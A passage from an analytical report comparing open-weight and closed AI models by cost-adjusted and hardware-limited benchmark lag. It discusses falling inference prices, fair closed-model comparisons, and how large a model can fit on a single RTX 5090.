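| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | – |

The software result is too uncertain to establish that the price fell. For science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

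Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that costs fall at a similar rate, very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher token price, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained on the output of larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks, so costs may fall more slowly for real work.

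*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes estimates as high as 900 times a year partly to better hardware, pricing decisions and heavier training of small models. Gundlach and colleagues add that earlier work measured the price per token, which doesn't account for the longer outputs of reasoning models.

The cost of setting a new record, by contrast, rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, so part of the closed frontier's progress came from spending more. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores improved by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 after adjusting for cost. At the slower rate, the same gap in scores corresponds to almost twice as many months, so a small score gap at a fixed budget can still mean a long lag. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven record-setting models alone, but that is a very small sample.

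On the mathematics test, the budget mattered less. A model costing $0.10 matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months before.

### Whether cheap closed models are the proper comparison

Someone who would accept the quality of an older closed model doesn't have to pay for the newest one, so it seems unfair to compare a cheap open model with an expensive closed one and count the difference in cost as an advantage of openness.

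Older closed models are seldom cheap, however. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a developer changed a closed model's price. Closed developers usually lower prices by releasing a new model that is smaller or more efficient. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. A cost-matched lag fully reflects such improvements, which a lag based on best scores mostly misses. A fair comparison therefore sets open models against the cheap closed models on sale on the same day.

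The falling price of a fixed score gives a rough estimate of what a closed model released at the same time would cost. GLM-5.2 came out 4.3 months after Opus 4.6. If prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, a new closed model in June 2026 should have solved AISI's tasks for $6.65 to $8.52 each, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's $6.12 is only a little lower. For V4 Pro, the same calculation gives a closed price of $4.79 to $6.39, far above its actual $0.28. These estimates suggest that most of GLM-5.2's price advantage came from being newer, while most of V4 Pro's had other causes, though the price trend comes from science and mathematics questions and may not hold for cyber tasks.

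Direct cost comparisons give mixed results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results on 13 benchmarks. By November, Gundlach and colleagues found that open models made up much of the low- and mid-cost frontier on GPQA Diamond, while closed models held the top. The findings are compatible because CAISI compared American models only with DeepSeek's, whereas Gundlach and colleagues included other open models and used the cheapest host for each.

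When CAISI later chose GPT-5.4 mini to compare with V4 Pro, it excluded American models that cost significantly more per token. This could rule out a model that costs more per token but needs few tokens, and that might have been the cheapest closed option per solved task.

The objection is therefore right about method, and accounting for it removes much of the advantage of some open models. Open models still keep their lead at low budgets, since GLM-5.2 in June and V4 Flash 0731 later both led charts that included cheap closed models. Closed developers also keep cutting costs. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

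### A limit on hardware instead of money

Some users need a model that runs on their own computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card trailed the frontier. The card was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, or its predecessor for earlier dates. The estimate is the average time between the two groups' trend lines.

| Measure | Average lag (months) |
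|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 |

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The 12.4-month lag on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, fits that warning. The comparison also doesn't match running costs, because it limits hardware only for the open models.

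The size limit depends on how much text the model generates as it reasons. A 5090 has about 29.8 gibibytes of memory. Epoch AI allows 2 gibibytes for overheads and 6.6 for working memory at 8,000 tokens of text, which leaves room for about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens, which raises working memory to about 15 gibibytes and lowers the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters.

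On 5 August 2025, the best model under the higher limit was a 31-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. The first closed model in Epoch AI's data to score that high was o3-mini, 6.1 months earlier. Under the lower limit, the best model was gpt-oss-20B, which scored 49. OpenAI's o1 had passed that score 8.0 months earlier. Allowing for long reasoning adds almost two months to the lag, although techniques for shrinking the working memory could reduce the difference.

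As of October 2026, Epoch AI's published data for this study still ended in August 2025. Lags measured for the leading open models of 2026 can't be used to extend it, because those models are far too large to run on one card. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and its weights alone would fill 13 RTX 5090s even at 4 bits per parameter.
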